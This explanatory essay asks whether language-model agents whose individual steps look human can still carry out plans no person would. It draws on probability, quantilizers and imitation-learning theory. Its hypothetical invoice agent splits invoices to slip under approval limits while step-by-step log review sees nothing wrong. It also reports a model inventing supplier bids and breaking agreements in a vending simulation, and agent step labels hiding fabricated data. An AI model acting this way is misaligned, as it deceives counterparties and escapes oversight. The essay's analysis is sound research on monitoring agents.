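# Human-like steps and atypical plans in language-model agents

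## Steps, plans and what "human-like" means

A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of human writing to produce text one small piece at a time. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it open files, run programs and send messages, and that shows it the results, sometimes for thousands of actions in a row. Because the model learns from human writing, each thing an agent writes or does tends to look like something a person might have written or done. The whole course of action may or may not look human, which matters because people who supervise agents often look at one action at a time.

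Suppose a company asks an agent to get its customers to pay on time. Over a week the agent opens the ledger, searches customers' websites for their supplier guides, saves the guides, cancels some invoices with credit notes and issues new ones. Accounts clerks do all of these things, and a manager who checked ten random lines of the log would see only ordinary office work. But no employee would have spent the week as the agent did. It read the purchasing rules of all 600 customers, found the amount above which each one requires a second signature, and reissued every large invoice as several smaller ones just below that amount, so the money arrives quickly.

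### Models, reasoning and agents

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. The first and largest part of training consists only of predicting the next token in text people wrote and adjusting the model to make the actual token more probable. A base model is a model with only this training.

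A chain of thought is reasoning text that a model writes on the way to an answer or an action. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) explains that developers now train models further by reinforcement learning, which rewards chains that end in correct answers, and that those chains are often longer. Models trained this way are called reasoning models. Their chains often include "wait" and "aha" and read like someone thinking aloud. The paper cautions that these readable steps may not be the real process behind the answer, though it is tempting to assume they are. "Human-like" therefore describes what a model writes and does, since a model can write exactly what a person would write through a computation unlike anything in a human head.

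A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. It calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools, memory and subtasks. A trajectory is the full record of a run, including dead ends, corrections and the results of actions. Trajectories can be very long. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a single agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, handling stock, prices and supplier negotiations over many millions of tokens.

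### How large is a step?

A step is one unit of a model's output, and researchers use units of very different sizes. The smallest is the token, followed by the sentence of reasoning and then the tool call, which is an instruction to software, such as "create invoice". In the invoice case, whether a step looks ordinary depends on the unit. Every token is unremarkable; "invoice", for example, is a natural word after "issue a new". One sentence of the agent's reasoning is peculiar: this customer's limit is 5,000, so two invoices of 4,900 will avoid the second signature. The tool call that follows creates an invoice for 4,900 and looks like any other.

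*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) uses all three sizes of step. It groups the tokens of an agent's reasoning into 153,622 sentences and treats the final action, a move in some direction, separately. It then locates the agent's decision in two ways. The first method interrupts the reasoning at up to 80 points, typically 20 tokens apart, records which move the model favours at each, and looks for the point after which the favourite never changes. The second looks for the first concluding sentence that names the move the agent finally makes, provided no later sentence names a different one. The two methods can place the decision at different points, so the step at which the agent decided depends on the unit used.

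*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) argues for analyzing reasoning by the sentence. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so sentences are easier to analyze than individual tokens. The paper also found that a few sentences influence the later reasoning far more than the rest, typically those that set a plan or turn back from one. Judging a trajectory by its average step can therefore mislead, because many ordinary sentences may follow from a single unusual one.

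The boundaries of a sentence-sized step are partly a convention. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) uses sentences as the basic units. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), most researchers split the text at blank lines, which can put a boundary in the middle of a piece of code or an algebraic derivation. That paper splits at a blank line only if it follows the end of a sentence. *When2Think* (2026) describes a larger unit, the "thought", which is a series of steps that follows one line of argument. Words such as "Alternatively" mark the change to the next thought.

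The best evidence that step size matters comes from *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), which recorded 48 human workers and four agent systems on 16 office tasks, including data analysis, writing and design. People averaged 981 actions per task, even after the researchers merged runs of keystrokes, while agents averaged 34, partly because a single "key press" by an agent could enter an entire file. These raw counts were useless for comparison, so the researchers grouped actions into workflow steps, each serving a distinct sub-goal. At the top level, humans and agents shared 83.0% of their steps, nearly always in the same order. Human workers who didn't use AI tools matched one another at 84.0%, so by this measure agents were about as similar to people as people were to each other.

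One level down, the agents' steps mostly differed from the humans'. They matched the steps of people who wrote programs for the task 34.9% of the time, and those of people who did not 7.1% of the time. The agents wrote code for nearly everything, including slides and logos, while the humans used Excel and PowerPoint.

The 83% figure is also somewhat suspect. A language model wrote the step descriptions and proposed the matches, which people then corrected. Wang and colleagues admit that the descriptions often restated the user's instruction even when the agent had done something else. One step was labeled as extracting data from receipts when the agent had made the entries up. Some of the agreement at the top level must therefore come from humans and agents having received the same instructions.

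A plan is the strategy that a sequence of steps carries out, described by its aims and main choices rather than its wording. The level of detail also matters here. "Review overdue accounts, correct the invoices, send them out" is general enough to describe both the agent's week and a clerk's, while including every keystroke would make every plan unique. For the invoice agent, the description should include the choice to slice the invoices but not the order in which it visited the 600 websites.

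### Typical, recognisable, acceptable

A step or plan is human-typical when people in the same situation would choose it with ordinary probability. For a step, the situation includes everything that came before, so downloading a 400th supplier guide is typical for someone who has just downloaded 399, even though hardly anyone downloads that many.

A step is recognisable when a competent person would understand it and could have taken it, even if people rarely do. If a clerk cannot find out how many units a customer received, for example, she might ask the courier for the weight of the parcel and divide it by the weight of one unit. Anyone in the office would follow her reasoning, but most would never have thought of it, so the step is recognisable but not human-typical. Reviewers of an agent's log see such steps constantly, and I would guess more often than they notice, because they naturally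 check whether a line makes sense and the log doesn't show how often people do the same thing.

An atypical plan is one that people in the same position would almost never carry out as a whole, whether or not it works. The everyday description of such a plan, "no human would follow it", can mean several things that need different evidence. It can mean that nobody has ever followed the plan. That is a claim about what people have done in the past, and a lack of precedent is often harmless, because many good ideas were new and people adopted them as soon as they heard them.

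It can also mean that nobody would bother. A clerk could read 600 supplier guides, but the wages would cost more than the late payments. An agent could do it for much less. The human workers whom Wang and colleagues hired charged $24.79 per task on average, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39, though the agents' work was worse. What people typically do reflects what their time costs, so some plans that would look bizarre in a person are economical for an agent, provided its work is good enough.

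The phrase can also mean that nobody would find the plan acceptable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ran a simulated vending business against rivals for a year. It reached a record mean balance of $11,182, but it also made up supplier bids, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. People would condemn this, but they may also do it, since inventing a rival offer is an old haggling trick. Acceptability depends on standards of conduct and typicality on how often people do something, so a plan can be unacceptable without being unusual, or the reverse.

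The Opus 5 plan made money, but some other courses of action that no shopkeeper would take simply fail. In the original *Vending-Bench* (2025), agents misread their situation, believing for instance that an order had arrived early, and then fell into loops or gave up the business. Even the strongest model in that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had such runs. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls this pattern a meltdown, in which an agent goes from coherent but mistaken behaviour to looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. It detects meltdowns by tracking how disordered the tool calls become within a moving window. Such a method should catch an agent that has become incoherent, but it has no obvious way to catch the invoice agent, whose calls are orderly all week.

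### From steps to plans

The reasoning that leads people to expect human-typical plans from language models goes roughly like this:

1. The model imitates human text.
2. So each step it takes is human-typical.
3. A plan is nothing but its steps.
4. So the plan is human-typical.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave an early account of agents that work through human-like steps in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). He argued that agents built from language models are an unusually safe route to powerful AI. An agent such as AutoGPT, an early scaffold, pursues a goal through individual steps that a human would rate highly, and it uses the model's predictions of what humans would do at every step. In the discussion of the post, Christiano said he expected AI systems to learn to imitate human cognitive steps and then combine them to achieve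 impressive performance.

Christiano's version is more careful than the four lines above. It concerns steps that people would rate highly, which are not always the steps they usually take; people would rate the clerk with the parcel highly, for example. He also held that the models of the time would avoid any sub-plan that humans would consider unacceptable, so his argument did not rest on individual steps alone. The Opus 5 result counts against extending that claim about sub-plans to later models, though it comes from a simulation. Christiano limited his case for safety to agents made of parts that humans can understand, and he thought it had little relevance to systems that developers optimise end to end for results.

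The first premise supports the second less strongly than it seems to. Human text includes tables of experimental results and news of events that its authors could not have foreseen, so learning to predict text is not quite learning to be like its authors. An agent deep in a long task may also face a situation no one has written about, where there is little human behaviour to imitate. Reinforcement learning adds pressure away from imitation, because it rewards steps for their outcomes.

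Even if every step is human-typical, the last line does not follow logically. Inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it is known as the fallacy of composition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an investigative team, which can be poor even if every member is an excellent researcher, because the members cannot work together. But inferences of this form are not always mistaken. If all the parts of a chair are wooden, the chair is wooden. *Ubiquity, Ambiguity, And Metarationality* (2014) suggests that accusations of this fallacy are the best place to look for it, and that the label has at least three meanings, which people often confuse.

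In *The fallacies of composition and division*, van Eemeren and Grootendorst argue that a property passes automatically between parts and whole only if it is absolute, meaning that it involves no comparison with a standard, and does not depend on how the parts fit together. A heap of green peas is green, but a heap of small peas need not be small, because peas are judged small against other peas and heaps against other heaps. Being poisonous depends on how the parts are combined, since sodium and chlorine are each poisonous but their compound is table salt.

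Human-typical steps can make up a plan that isn't human-typical, for two reasons. First, the standard changes between premise and conclusion, because a step is compared with what people do at that point and a plan with what people do over a whole week. Second, whether a plan is human-typical depends on how its steps are arranged, since the same credit notes and invoices could have served an ordinary correction of billing errors. The Fallacy Files' *Composition* offers a closer parallel when it points out that the human body consists of cells too small to see. Similarly, an oddity too slight to notice in any one step could be obvious in the whole plan.

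The test shows only that human-typical steps don't guarantee a human-typical plan. The plan may still be human-typical, and there is a decent reason to expect it often will be. Models learn from text that contains whole proofs, projects and business letters as well as sentences, and they choose each step in view of what came before, so they can learn the shape of human plans along with their parts. This is more doubtful for long plans, because small departures from human habit might add up over thousands of steps. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst give the example of a machine that is heavy for a machine even though each part is light for a part. Much of whether the same happens with plans can be worked out from the rules of probability.

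## What the likelihood of single steps says about a whole plan

The chain rule of probability connects steps to plans. The probability of a whole sequence is the probability of its first step, multiplied by the probability of the second step given the first, then by the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. For a run of n steps,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

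where the vertical bar means "given". Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, use this formula to describe how a language model generates text, with one factor for each token. It holds just as well when the steps are sentences or tool calls.

Let P stand for the probabilities with which people act and Q for those of an agent. Suppose that at every point the agent could reach, Q gives each possible next step the same probability as P does, given the full history. The probability of a complete run is the product of the probabilities of its steps and of their results, such as a search page or a customer's reply. If the results are also as probable for the agent as for a person, then so is every complete run. The same is true of every plan, because a plan's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the runs that carry it out.

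The argument from human steps to human plans is valid if the agent matches the human probability of every step after every history. This premise is much stronger than "each step is human-typical".

The invoice agent from the previous section shows the difference. Suppose a clerk who has started reading supplier guides has a 99% chance of going on to the next one each time she finishes a guide. Every download is then highly typical given the ones before it. But the chance that she reads all 600 is 0.99^599, or about 0.0024, so roughly one clerk in 400 would finish, and a perfect imitator of clerks would finish just as rarely. An agent that finishes every time isn't a perfect imitator, even though none of its steps looks odd.

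Real agents miss the exact condition in several ways, and some of them matter far more than others.

### Remembering too little

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave the classic example of steps that are right only over a short range. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948), he built a series of imitations of English by hand. For the version based on pairs of letters, he described opening a book at random and copying a letter, then opening it at another page, reading until that letter appeared, and copying the letter after it. The same procedure with words gives text in which each word follows the previous one as often as it does in real English. His sample of this text begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer that the character of", but makes no sense as a whole.

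Shannon replaced each factor in the chain rule with the probability of a word given only the word before it. Each word is then drawn faithfully from human usage, but the draw ignores nearly all of the earlier words. He noticed that such samples hold together over about twice the range used to make them, and he thought a ten-word stretch of this one was quite reasonable. A reader who saw only a few words at a time would find little to object to.

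A clerk who remembers only her last action might issue a credit note after finding an error, issue a new invoice after a credit note, and check for errors after a new invoice. Each step is correct office practice. However, if the "error" is a customer's unusual but genuine discount, she will repeat the three steps until someone stops her. Modern language models take far more of the history into account than this clerk does, but an agent's run can be longer than the text its model can process at once, and the scaffold then has to give the model excerpts or notes.

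A short memory is harmless if it holds everything in the past that bears on the next step. The previous word of an English sentence is not enough, but in other cases a small piece of information is, and then short, local steps can reach results that no one in the training data reached. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied such cases systematically to learn why writing out intermediate steps helps a language model when the steps add no new information about the world. Their everyday example is the climate of France's capital. Encyclopedia pages about countries name the capital, and pages about cities describe the climate, but few pages connect a country directly to its capital's climate. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use both kinds of page.

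To test the idea, they invented small worlds of 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, with random links through which some variables influenced others. They trained a small language model from scratch on a million descriptions of each world. Each description listed only a cluster of closely linked variables, much as a document covers only a few related topics. For 25 pairs of variables in each world, they made sure that no description included both. They chose pairs that were not directly linked but were related strongly enough that knowing one variable made the other much easier to predict.

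Then they asked the model for the probability of one member of a pair given the value of the other. It could answer immediately, or it could first write down values for other variables of its own choosing. With ten such attempts averaged, answers that went through intermediate variables were significantly closer to the truth than immediate ones. The mathematics is simple if a single variable B carries all of A's influence on C:

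P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) · P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B

The model had seen A with B and B with C, so it could estimate both factors and combine them. Prystawski and colleagues also proved this for an idealised case in which the variables form a chain and the learner sees only neighbouring pairs. The best direct estimate for a distant pair then contains no information about how the two variables are related. Stepping along the chain gives a mix of that uninformed estimate and the true value, which is always closer to the truth.

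In the controls, intermediate steps gave no substantial benefit when each description listed nearly all the variables, and writing down irrelevant variables didn't help either. When the descriptions grouped variables that had little to do with one another, the model had no reliable links to combine. It picked intermediate variables that fully connected the pair 70% of the time with well-chosen clusters, against 34% with badly chosen clusters. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to do as well, even when its training data included the pairs in question.

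Like Shannon's nonsense, this result combines familiar pieces in a new way, but here the combination is useful. It bears on atypical plans because it shows how a model can connect things that its sources never connect. The invoice agent may have read that large invoices need a second signature, that second signatures cause delays, and that businesses can cancel and reissue invoices. It could put these facts together without having read about anyone who did. The experiment is limited as a model of planning because its worlds consist of bare variables and the model was estimating probabilities, not pursuing a goal. A new connection also isn't necessarily atypical, since a person who knew the same facts might make it at once.

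*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy et al., 2021) used a set of analyses called RAVEN to check whether structures in ordinary generated text had already appeared in the model's training data, and compared the rate with that of human text the model hadn't seen. At small scales, such as the grammatical link between two words, the models' text was less novel than people's. At the scale of whole sentence structures, it was as novel or more so. The models also sometimes copied long passages, some over 1,000 words long. The work dates from the time of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, so the rates are out of date. But the pattern fits the idea that familiar small pieces can make up unfamiliar larger ones, and that a model with the same training can also reproduce something large in full.

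### Small mismatches at every step

Now suppose an agent has the full history but its probabilities are slightly off. One standard measure of this error is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If it is 0.01, the two probabilities of any event differ by at most one percentage point.

Suppose a person and an agent do the same 200-step job, and the total variation distance between their next-step probabilities is at most 0.01 whenever their histories agree. Their random choices can then be paired so that, as long as their histories agree, they take the same next step with probability at least 0.99. The two runs stay identical for all 200 steps with probability at least 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, so the total variation distance between their complete runs is at most 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.87.

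That number is an upper limit, and the real gap may be far below it, though some agents do reach it. A clerk with a 1% chance of giving up after each guide differs by only 0.01 at each step from an agent that never gives up. Over 200 opportunities to stop, however, the clerk has a 0.13 chance of continuing through all of them, while the agent's chance is 1. The gap grows this large because the small differences are all in the same direction and affect the same outcome.

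By contrast, suppose an agent makes 200 unrelated choices between two options, each of which people choose half the time. If the agent chooses the first option 51% of the time, its gap per step is again 0.01. On average, it chooses the first option about 102 times and a person chooses it 100 times, but people's totals vary by about seven in either direction. The total variation between complete runs is only about 0.11, so an observer would have a hard time telling the agent from a person.

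The gap between plans can be even smaller, because grouping runs into plans can hide differences but can't create them. For example, if the agent differs from people only in the order in which it opens websites, its runs may look quite different while its plans are the same. However, the calculation assumes that the gap stays at 0.01 in every situation, and a real agent's errors may lead it into unfamiliar situations where the gap is larger.

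KL divergence separates the two agents more sharply. For complete runs it is the average, over the runs the agent actually produces, of the natural logarithm of Q divided by P. Both Q and P are products, and the logarithm of a product is a sum, so

KL(whole run) = Σ expected KL(step t, given the history)

where the expectation is over the histories that the agent reaches. Shannon derived the same kind of rule for uncertainty: the uncertainty of two events together is that of the first plus what remains of the second once the first is known.

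The agent that never gives up diverges from human behavior by ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, at each guide, which adds up to 2 nats over 200 guides. The agent that chooses one option 51% of the time diverges by about 0.0002 nats per choice, or 0.04 nats in total. Both changes shift one percentage point of probability, but here removing an option that people occasionally take produces about 50 times as much divergence as slightly changing the balance between two common ones.

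A departure from human behaviour can also be concentrated in one step. Shannon described "mixed" sources, which pick one of several processes at the start and then follow it for good. A clerk who settles on a way of collecting late payments is a bit like this. Suppose one clerk in 1,000 would decide to split invoices to avoid second signatures, while the agent always decides to and then does exactly what that rare clerk would do. That decision contributes all of the divergence, which is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. Averaged over a run of 1,000 steps, the divergence is below 0.007 nats per step, even though total variation over the whole run is 0.999. A manager who checks ten random lines of the log has a 1% chance of seeing the decision.

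My main reservation about reassuring averages is that average divergence can be low both in an almost entirely human-like run and in a run where a single unusual step determined everything that followed.

### A mild preference at every step

An agent may know very well what people do and still deliberately act differently, because its developers want it to do better than people. In the simplest version, the agent considers what people might do next, ranks the options by how well they serve the goal, and picks at random from the better half, choosing each option in proportion to how often people choose it. Each step is then something people often do.

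Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, worked out the consequences of this kind of choice and called an agent that makes it a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, which could reflect how likely people are to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected usefulness and draws at random from the top fraction q. Taylor meant it as a compromise between imitating people and maximising a goal, since a maximiser can find bizarre solutions whenever the goal leaves out something people care about. For example, a quantilizer meant to cure cancer would be unlikely to lower cancer rates by increasing another fatal illness, provided that action is very rare in the human distribution.

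The guarantee takes two lines to derive. Actions outside the best fraction get probability zero, and the rest must share all of the probability in their original proportions, so each of them becomes 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) = P(a)/q for the actions that remain, and 0 for all others

The limit on Q(a) also limits the agent's expected harm, for any measure of harm that is never negative, including one the designers forgot to mention. Expected harm is the sum of Q(a) times the harm from a, and Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q, so the agent's expected harm is at most 1/q times the human's. Choosing from the top half can at most double the expected harm, choosing from the top tenth can multiply it by at most 10, and choosing from the top hundredth by at most 100.

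That guarantee covers one choice. If the agent chooses from the better half at each of 50 steps, the ratios multiply by the chain rule, so each run it can produce is up to 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) times as likely for the agent as for a person. The corresponding KL divergence is 50 · ln 2, or about 35 nats. If the better half always contains exactly half of the human probability, all the agent's possible runs together would account for about one in 10¹⁵ human attempts.

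A plan can be very unusual even if each of its steps is normal. Similarly, heads is a normal result for any toss of a fair coin, but 50 heads in a row almost never happens.

The effect does not require human choices to be independent, like coin tosses. Some clerks are careful throughout, so a long series of good choices from them isn't surprising. But at each step, the agent's choice is compared with what people would do given the same history. Once the agent has double-checked the first few invoices, its record looks like a careful clerk's, and the options people would take from there are mostly those of careful clerks. Picking from the better half of these options doubles the ratio again, however careful the people in the comparison have become.

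An agent could instead choose once, among whole plans. It would consider all the 50-step plans that people carry out, rank them by their results, and draw from the better half in human proportions. No plan would then be more than twice as likely as it is for people, and the divergence would be ln 2, about 0.7 nats, however long the plans are. (The same limit of two applies to having a perfect imitator do the whole job twice and keeping the better attempt.) If one human plan in a million ends in a disaster that the ranking overlooks, the agent that chooses whole plans would cause it at most twice in a million attempts. For an agent that chooses step by step, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about a billion on the probability of disaster, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

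| | Better half at each of 50 steps | Better half of whole plans |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio to human probability | about 10¹⁵ | 2 |
| KL divergence | about 35 nats | about 0.7 nats |
| Chance of a one-in-a-million human disaster | no useful limit | at most two in a million |

MIRI notes that Taylor showed ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, but how poorly depends on the kind of harm. If each step causes harm independently of the others, and the agent's earlier choices don't affect the situations it faces later, choosing from the better half of actions at every step can at most double the expected total harm. For example, doubling the risk of a spelling mistake at each of fifty steps doubles the expected number of spelling mistakes. When the harm depends on a combination of steps, the doublings can multiply, as when an agent reissues invoices so that none of them reaches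 the limit for a second signature.

*When to use quantilization*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains why safety can be measured by the ratio of the probability that an agent takes an action to the probability that a person does. If the designers don't know which actions cause hidden harm, they have to allow for the possibility that it comes from exactly the actions the agent takes much more often than people do. A strategy's largest ratio limits how well it can protect against this. Once the designers have set a limit on the ratio, quantilizing performs best among the strategies that stay within it. Human experience is evidence about the plans people carry out, so it is less informative the more an agent concentrates on plans people rarely try.

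The essay is more pessimistic about fully general, autonomous tasks. An action's unforeseen consequences might then be enormously good or bad, and human actions could have acceptable results on average only because rare benefits offset rare harms. Under that assumption, even a single mild selection is not guaranteed to be safe, because it might discard the beneficial actions. Only exact imitation is safe. This seems too strict for collecting late payments, where the possible harms are large but not unlimited. The assumption also rules out nearly everything that makes an agent useful, apart from its speed.

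### The likeliest step, and why ordinary plans are improbable

One way to try to keep an agent human-like is to have it always take the step that people are most likely to take. Early language models showed how this approach affects text. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 the openings of web documents, generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each method of picking tokens, and compared them with what people had written.

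| | Perplexity | Passages ending in a repeated phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Always the likeliest token | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Random draws from the model's full distribution | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Random draws from the most likely tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. A value of 12 means that the model was about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. Always taking the most likely token gave extremely predictable text, and almost three quarters of the passages ended by repeating the same phrase at least three times in a row. A related method, which searches for a continuation with high overall probability, kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, because each repetition made the next one more likely.

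Random draws from the full distribution had the opposite problem and produced incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed this to the model giving slightly too much total probability to tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, a small mismatch of the kind described above. Leaving out the least likely tokens at each step brought the text's perplexity close to that of human writing. Loops remained rare, though very slightly more common than with draws from the full distribution.

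Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people don't write the most probable text because they avoid stating the obvious, so they regularly choose a less predictable but more informative word. They doubted that larger models trained in the same way would solve the problem. Later work attributes more of the looping to the training data. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) found that models loop more when their training text contains more repetition, and much less when training makes them ignore some of the repeated words. They argue that several earlier remedies worked for this reason, even if they were designed with something else in mind. *DharmaOCR* (2026), which develops small models for extracting text from documents, still treats looping as a practical problem. It reviews explanations based on the data, token selection and the models' internal workings,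 and concludes that there is no single cause. The 2019 figures are therefore best read as a demonstration on one old model, not as an estimate of how often current models loop.

People practically never write passages made only of the likeliest tokens. At the average perplexities in the table, however, GPT-2 assigns a 200-token passage of this kind about 10¹⁸³ times the probability it assigns one that a person wrote.

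Shannon had explained decades earlier how this can happen. He proved that if a source behaves in a statistically uniform way, nearly all the long sequences it produces have about the same probability. If the source's entropy, meaning its average uncertainty per symbol, is H bits, a long sequence of N symbols will almost certainly be one of about 2ᴴᴺ sequences that each have a probability close to 2⁻ᴴᴺ. These sequences are called the typical set. Each is extremely improbable, and the most probable sequence may be outside the set.

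Suppose a clerk takes 100 steps a week and has a 90% chance of following the standard procedure at each one, independently of the others. Her most probable sequence of steps, by far, is the one with no departures from the procedure, but its probability is only 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one week in 38,000. About 94% of her weeks contain between five and fifteen departures, although each specific sequence with exactly ten has a probability of less than one in 100 trillion. An agent that always took her most likely step would never depart from the procedure, which a colleague who knew her well might find unlike her.

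Every long run of human work has a low probability if it is recorded in enough detail, so a low probability is no sign that a plan is atypical. A clerk who visits 600 websites in random order could do so in about 10¹⁴⁰⁸ different orders, so whichever order she takes is extremely improbable, even if her plan is typical. To find out whether her plan is unusual, one has to add up the probabilities of all the runs with the same aims and main choices, and then compare the total with those of other plans described in equal detail.

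A normal probability doesn't show that a plan is typical either. In the coin example, 50 heads in a row are as likely as any other sequence of 50 tosses, so a score based on the likelihood of each toss would be the same for all of them. Similarly, if an agent always chooses from the better half of its options, and those options are individually as common among people as the worse ones, its runs get the same likelihood scores as human runs, even though people would almost never choose so well 50 times in a row. A reviewer can detect the difference from the pattern in the agent's choices, but has to think of looking for it.

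To estimate how common a whole plan is among people, we need records of people doing the whole job. Wang and colleagues recorded 48 workers, which is a start, but a sample of that size would usually miss a plan that only one worker in 1,000 adopts.

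## How small errors add up, and what correcting them does

The gap between an agent and a person tends to widen after a mistake, because the mistake puts the agent in a situation that its human examples don't cover. The calculations for a 200-step job didn't include this effect. They were based on a gap that stays the same size throughout.

Suppose an agent has learned bookkeeping from the records of good clerks, and one day it posts a payment to the wrong customer. The ledger now shows a credit the first customer isn't owed, and it lists the customer who paid as in arrears. Good clerks seldom produce such a ledger, so their records contain few examples of how to handle one. The agent sends a reminder to the customer who paid, gets an angry reply, and issues a refund to calm him. Each step makes the agent's situation less like any in the records.

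### How an imitator drifts

Imitation learning trains a program to copy demonstrators' decisions. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded decision as a separate example, as if the program's choices had no effect on what it sees next. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that ignoring this effect makes errors compound, and derived an upper limit on the resulting loss in performance that grows with the square of the task's length. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, restate the limit as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the imitator's error rate per action in the situations that demonstrators reach.

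The square appears because there are T opportunities to slip, and each slip can spoil up to T steps. An imitator that slips once in 1,000 steps and always recovers at the next step makes an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-step task and 0.2 in a 200-step task. If it never recovers, and every step after the first slip is wrong, the averages are about 5 and 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of mistakes.

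One remedy is to collect human examples from the situations the imitator gets itself into. DAgger, a method from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), does this in rounds. In each round, the imitator runs, the demonstrator gives the right action for each point it reached, and the imitator trains again on all the old and new examples. After a few rounds, the data would include ledgers with misposted payments and what a clerk does about them. The researchers tested DAgger on steering a car in a racing game, with a human expert as the demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the demonstrator. DAgger outperformed earlier approaches on both.

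Later theory is more favorable to plain copying. The T² limit starts from an error rate per action and assumes the worst after an error. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) instead compares the whole runs of the demonstrators with those of an imitator trained on N demonstrated runs. When the numbers of situations and actions are finite, the KL divergence between them, averaged over the demonstrators' runs, is at most roughly proportional to the length of the task divided by N. A task twice as long therefore needs about twice as many recorded runs for the same guarantee. If the divergence is 0.02 nats, the probability of any plan differs by at most ten percentage points between the imitator and the demonstrators.

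Even this growth with length comes from learning a separate rule for each step. Suppose a clerk follows one rule all week, and the imitator picks that rule from a list of M candidates by checking which makes the recorded runs most probable. A standard statistical bound then limits the mismatch between whole runs to the order of ln(M)/N, where N is the number of recorded runs, however long the runs are. A longer run gives a wrong rule more chances to cause errors, but it also provides more evidence against that rule.

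Long tasks are riskiest when there are few recordings of the whole job, or when the imitator can't represent what the demonstrators were doing. Both conditions are likely for a language-model agent on a long task. For example, the internet has many invoices and plenty of advice about them, but hardly any complete logs of a clerk's week.

### An imitator that asks for help

DAgger needs a task that can start again after a failure. Cohen and colleagues compare this to a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Their other example is a program that imitates a sales representative writing to potential clients. It can't restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation would anticipate everything clients might want.

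Their imitator therefore learns during a single run that never restarts, and it asks the demonstrator when it is unsure. It starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight, which it updates whenever it sees the demonstrator act. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability given by any model that has substantial weight. Suppose one model gives a probability of 0.9 that the clerk would issue a credit note and 0.1 that the clerk would phone the customer, while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator issues a credit note with probability 0.6 and phones with probability 0.1. With the remaining probability of 0.3, it hands the decision to the clerk.

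In a toy example, the imitator stood in for a travel agent who chooses the features of restaurants for three fussy clients. It started with about half a million models of the agent. A client would quit once the recommendations looked 100 times more likely to come from some other set of preferences. Over 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

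Cohen and colleagues proved that the requests become rarer over time and that, with high probability, an event that is very unlikely when the demonstrator acts stays unlikely when the imitator acts. A strange plan is one such event, so this is the closest result in the literature to the conclusion that human-like steps make human-like plans. The guarantee assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, which the researchers concede is often unrealistic when the demonstrator is a person.

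The guarantee is also numerically very weak. With the toy example's settings and equal starting weights, the formula limits an event's probability to less than 1 only if the demonstrator's own probability for it has more than 10¹⁹ zeros after the decimal point. The theorem is best read as proof that such a guarantee can exist. The imitator did far better with the fussy clients than the theorem guarantees.

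A language model has no comparable rule built in. When its training data include little about a situation, it still assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one.

### Does one mistake ruin a long output?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, made compounding error into a general argument against systems that write one token at a time. He presented it in a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" for a debate at New York University in March 2023. The argument has four lines:

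1. Each new token has some probability e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers.
2. This probability is the same at every token and independent of what came before.
3. Once outside, the output never gets back.
4. So an output of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

At a 1% error rate per step, the probability that 1,000 steps all succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. The arithmetic is right, but whether it describes real models depends on whether the premises hold.

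The first assumption is reasonable for a sum or a chess move but fits most writing poorly, because many continuations are acceptable and most tokens carry little risk. The second assumption matters more than it seems to. Suppose every token is wrong in one output out of 100, and the other 99 outputs are perfect. The average error rate per token is still 1%, but 99% of the outputs are correct, however long they are. Clustering errors in this way leaves more outputs correct, because additional errors fall in an output that is already wrong.

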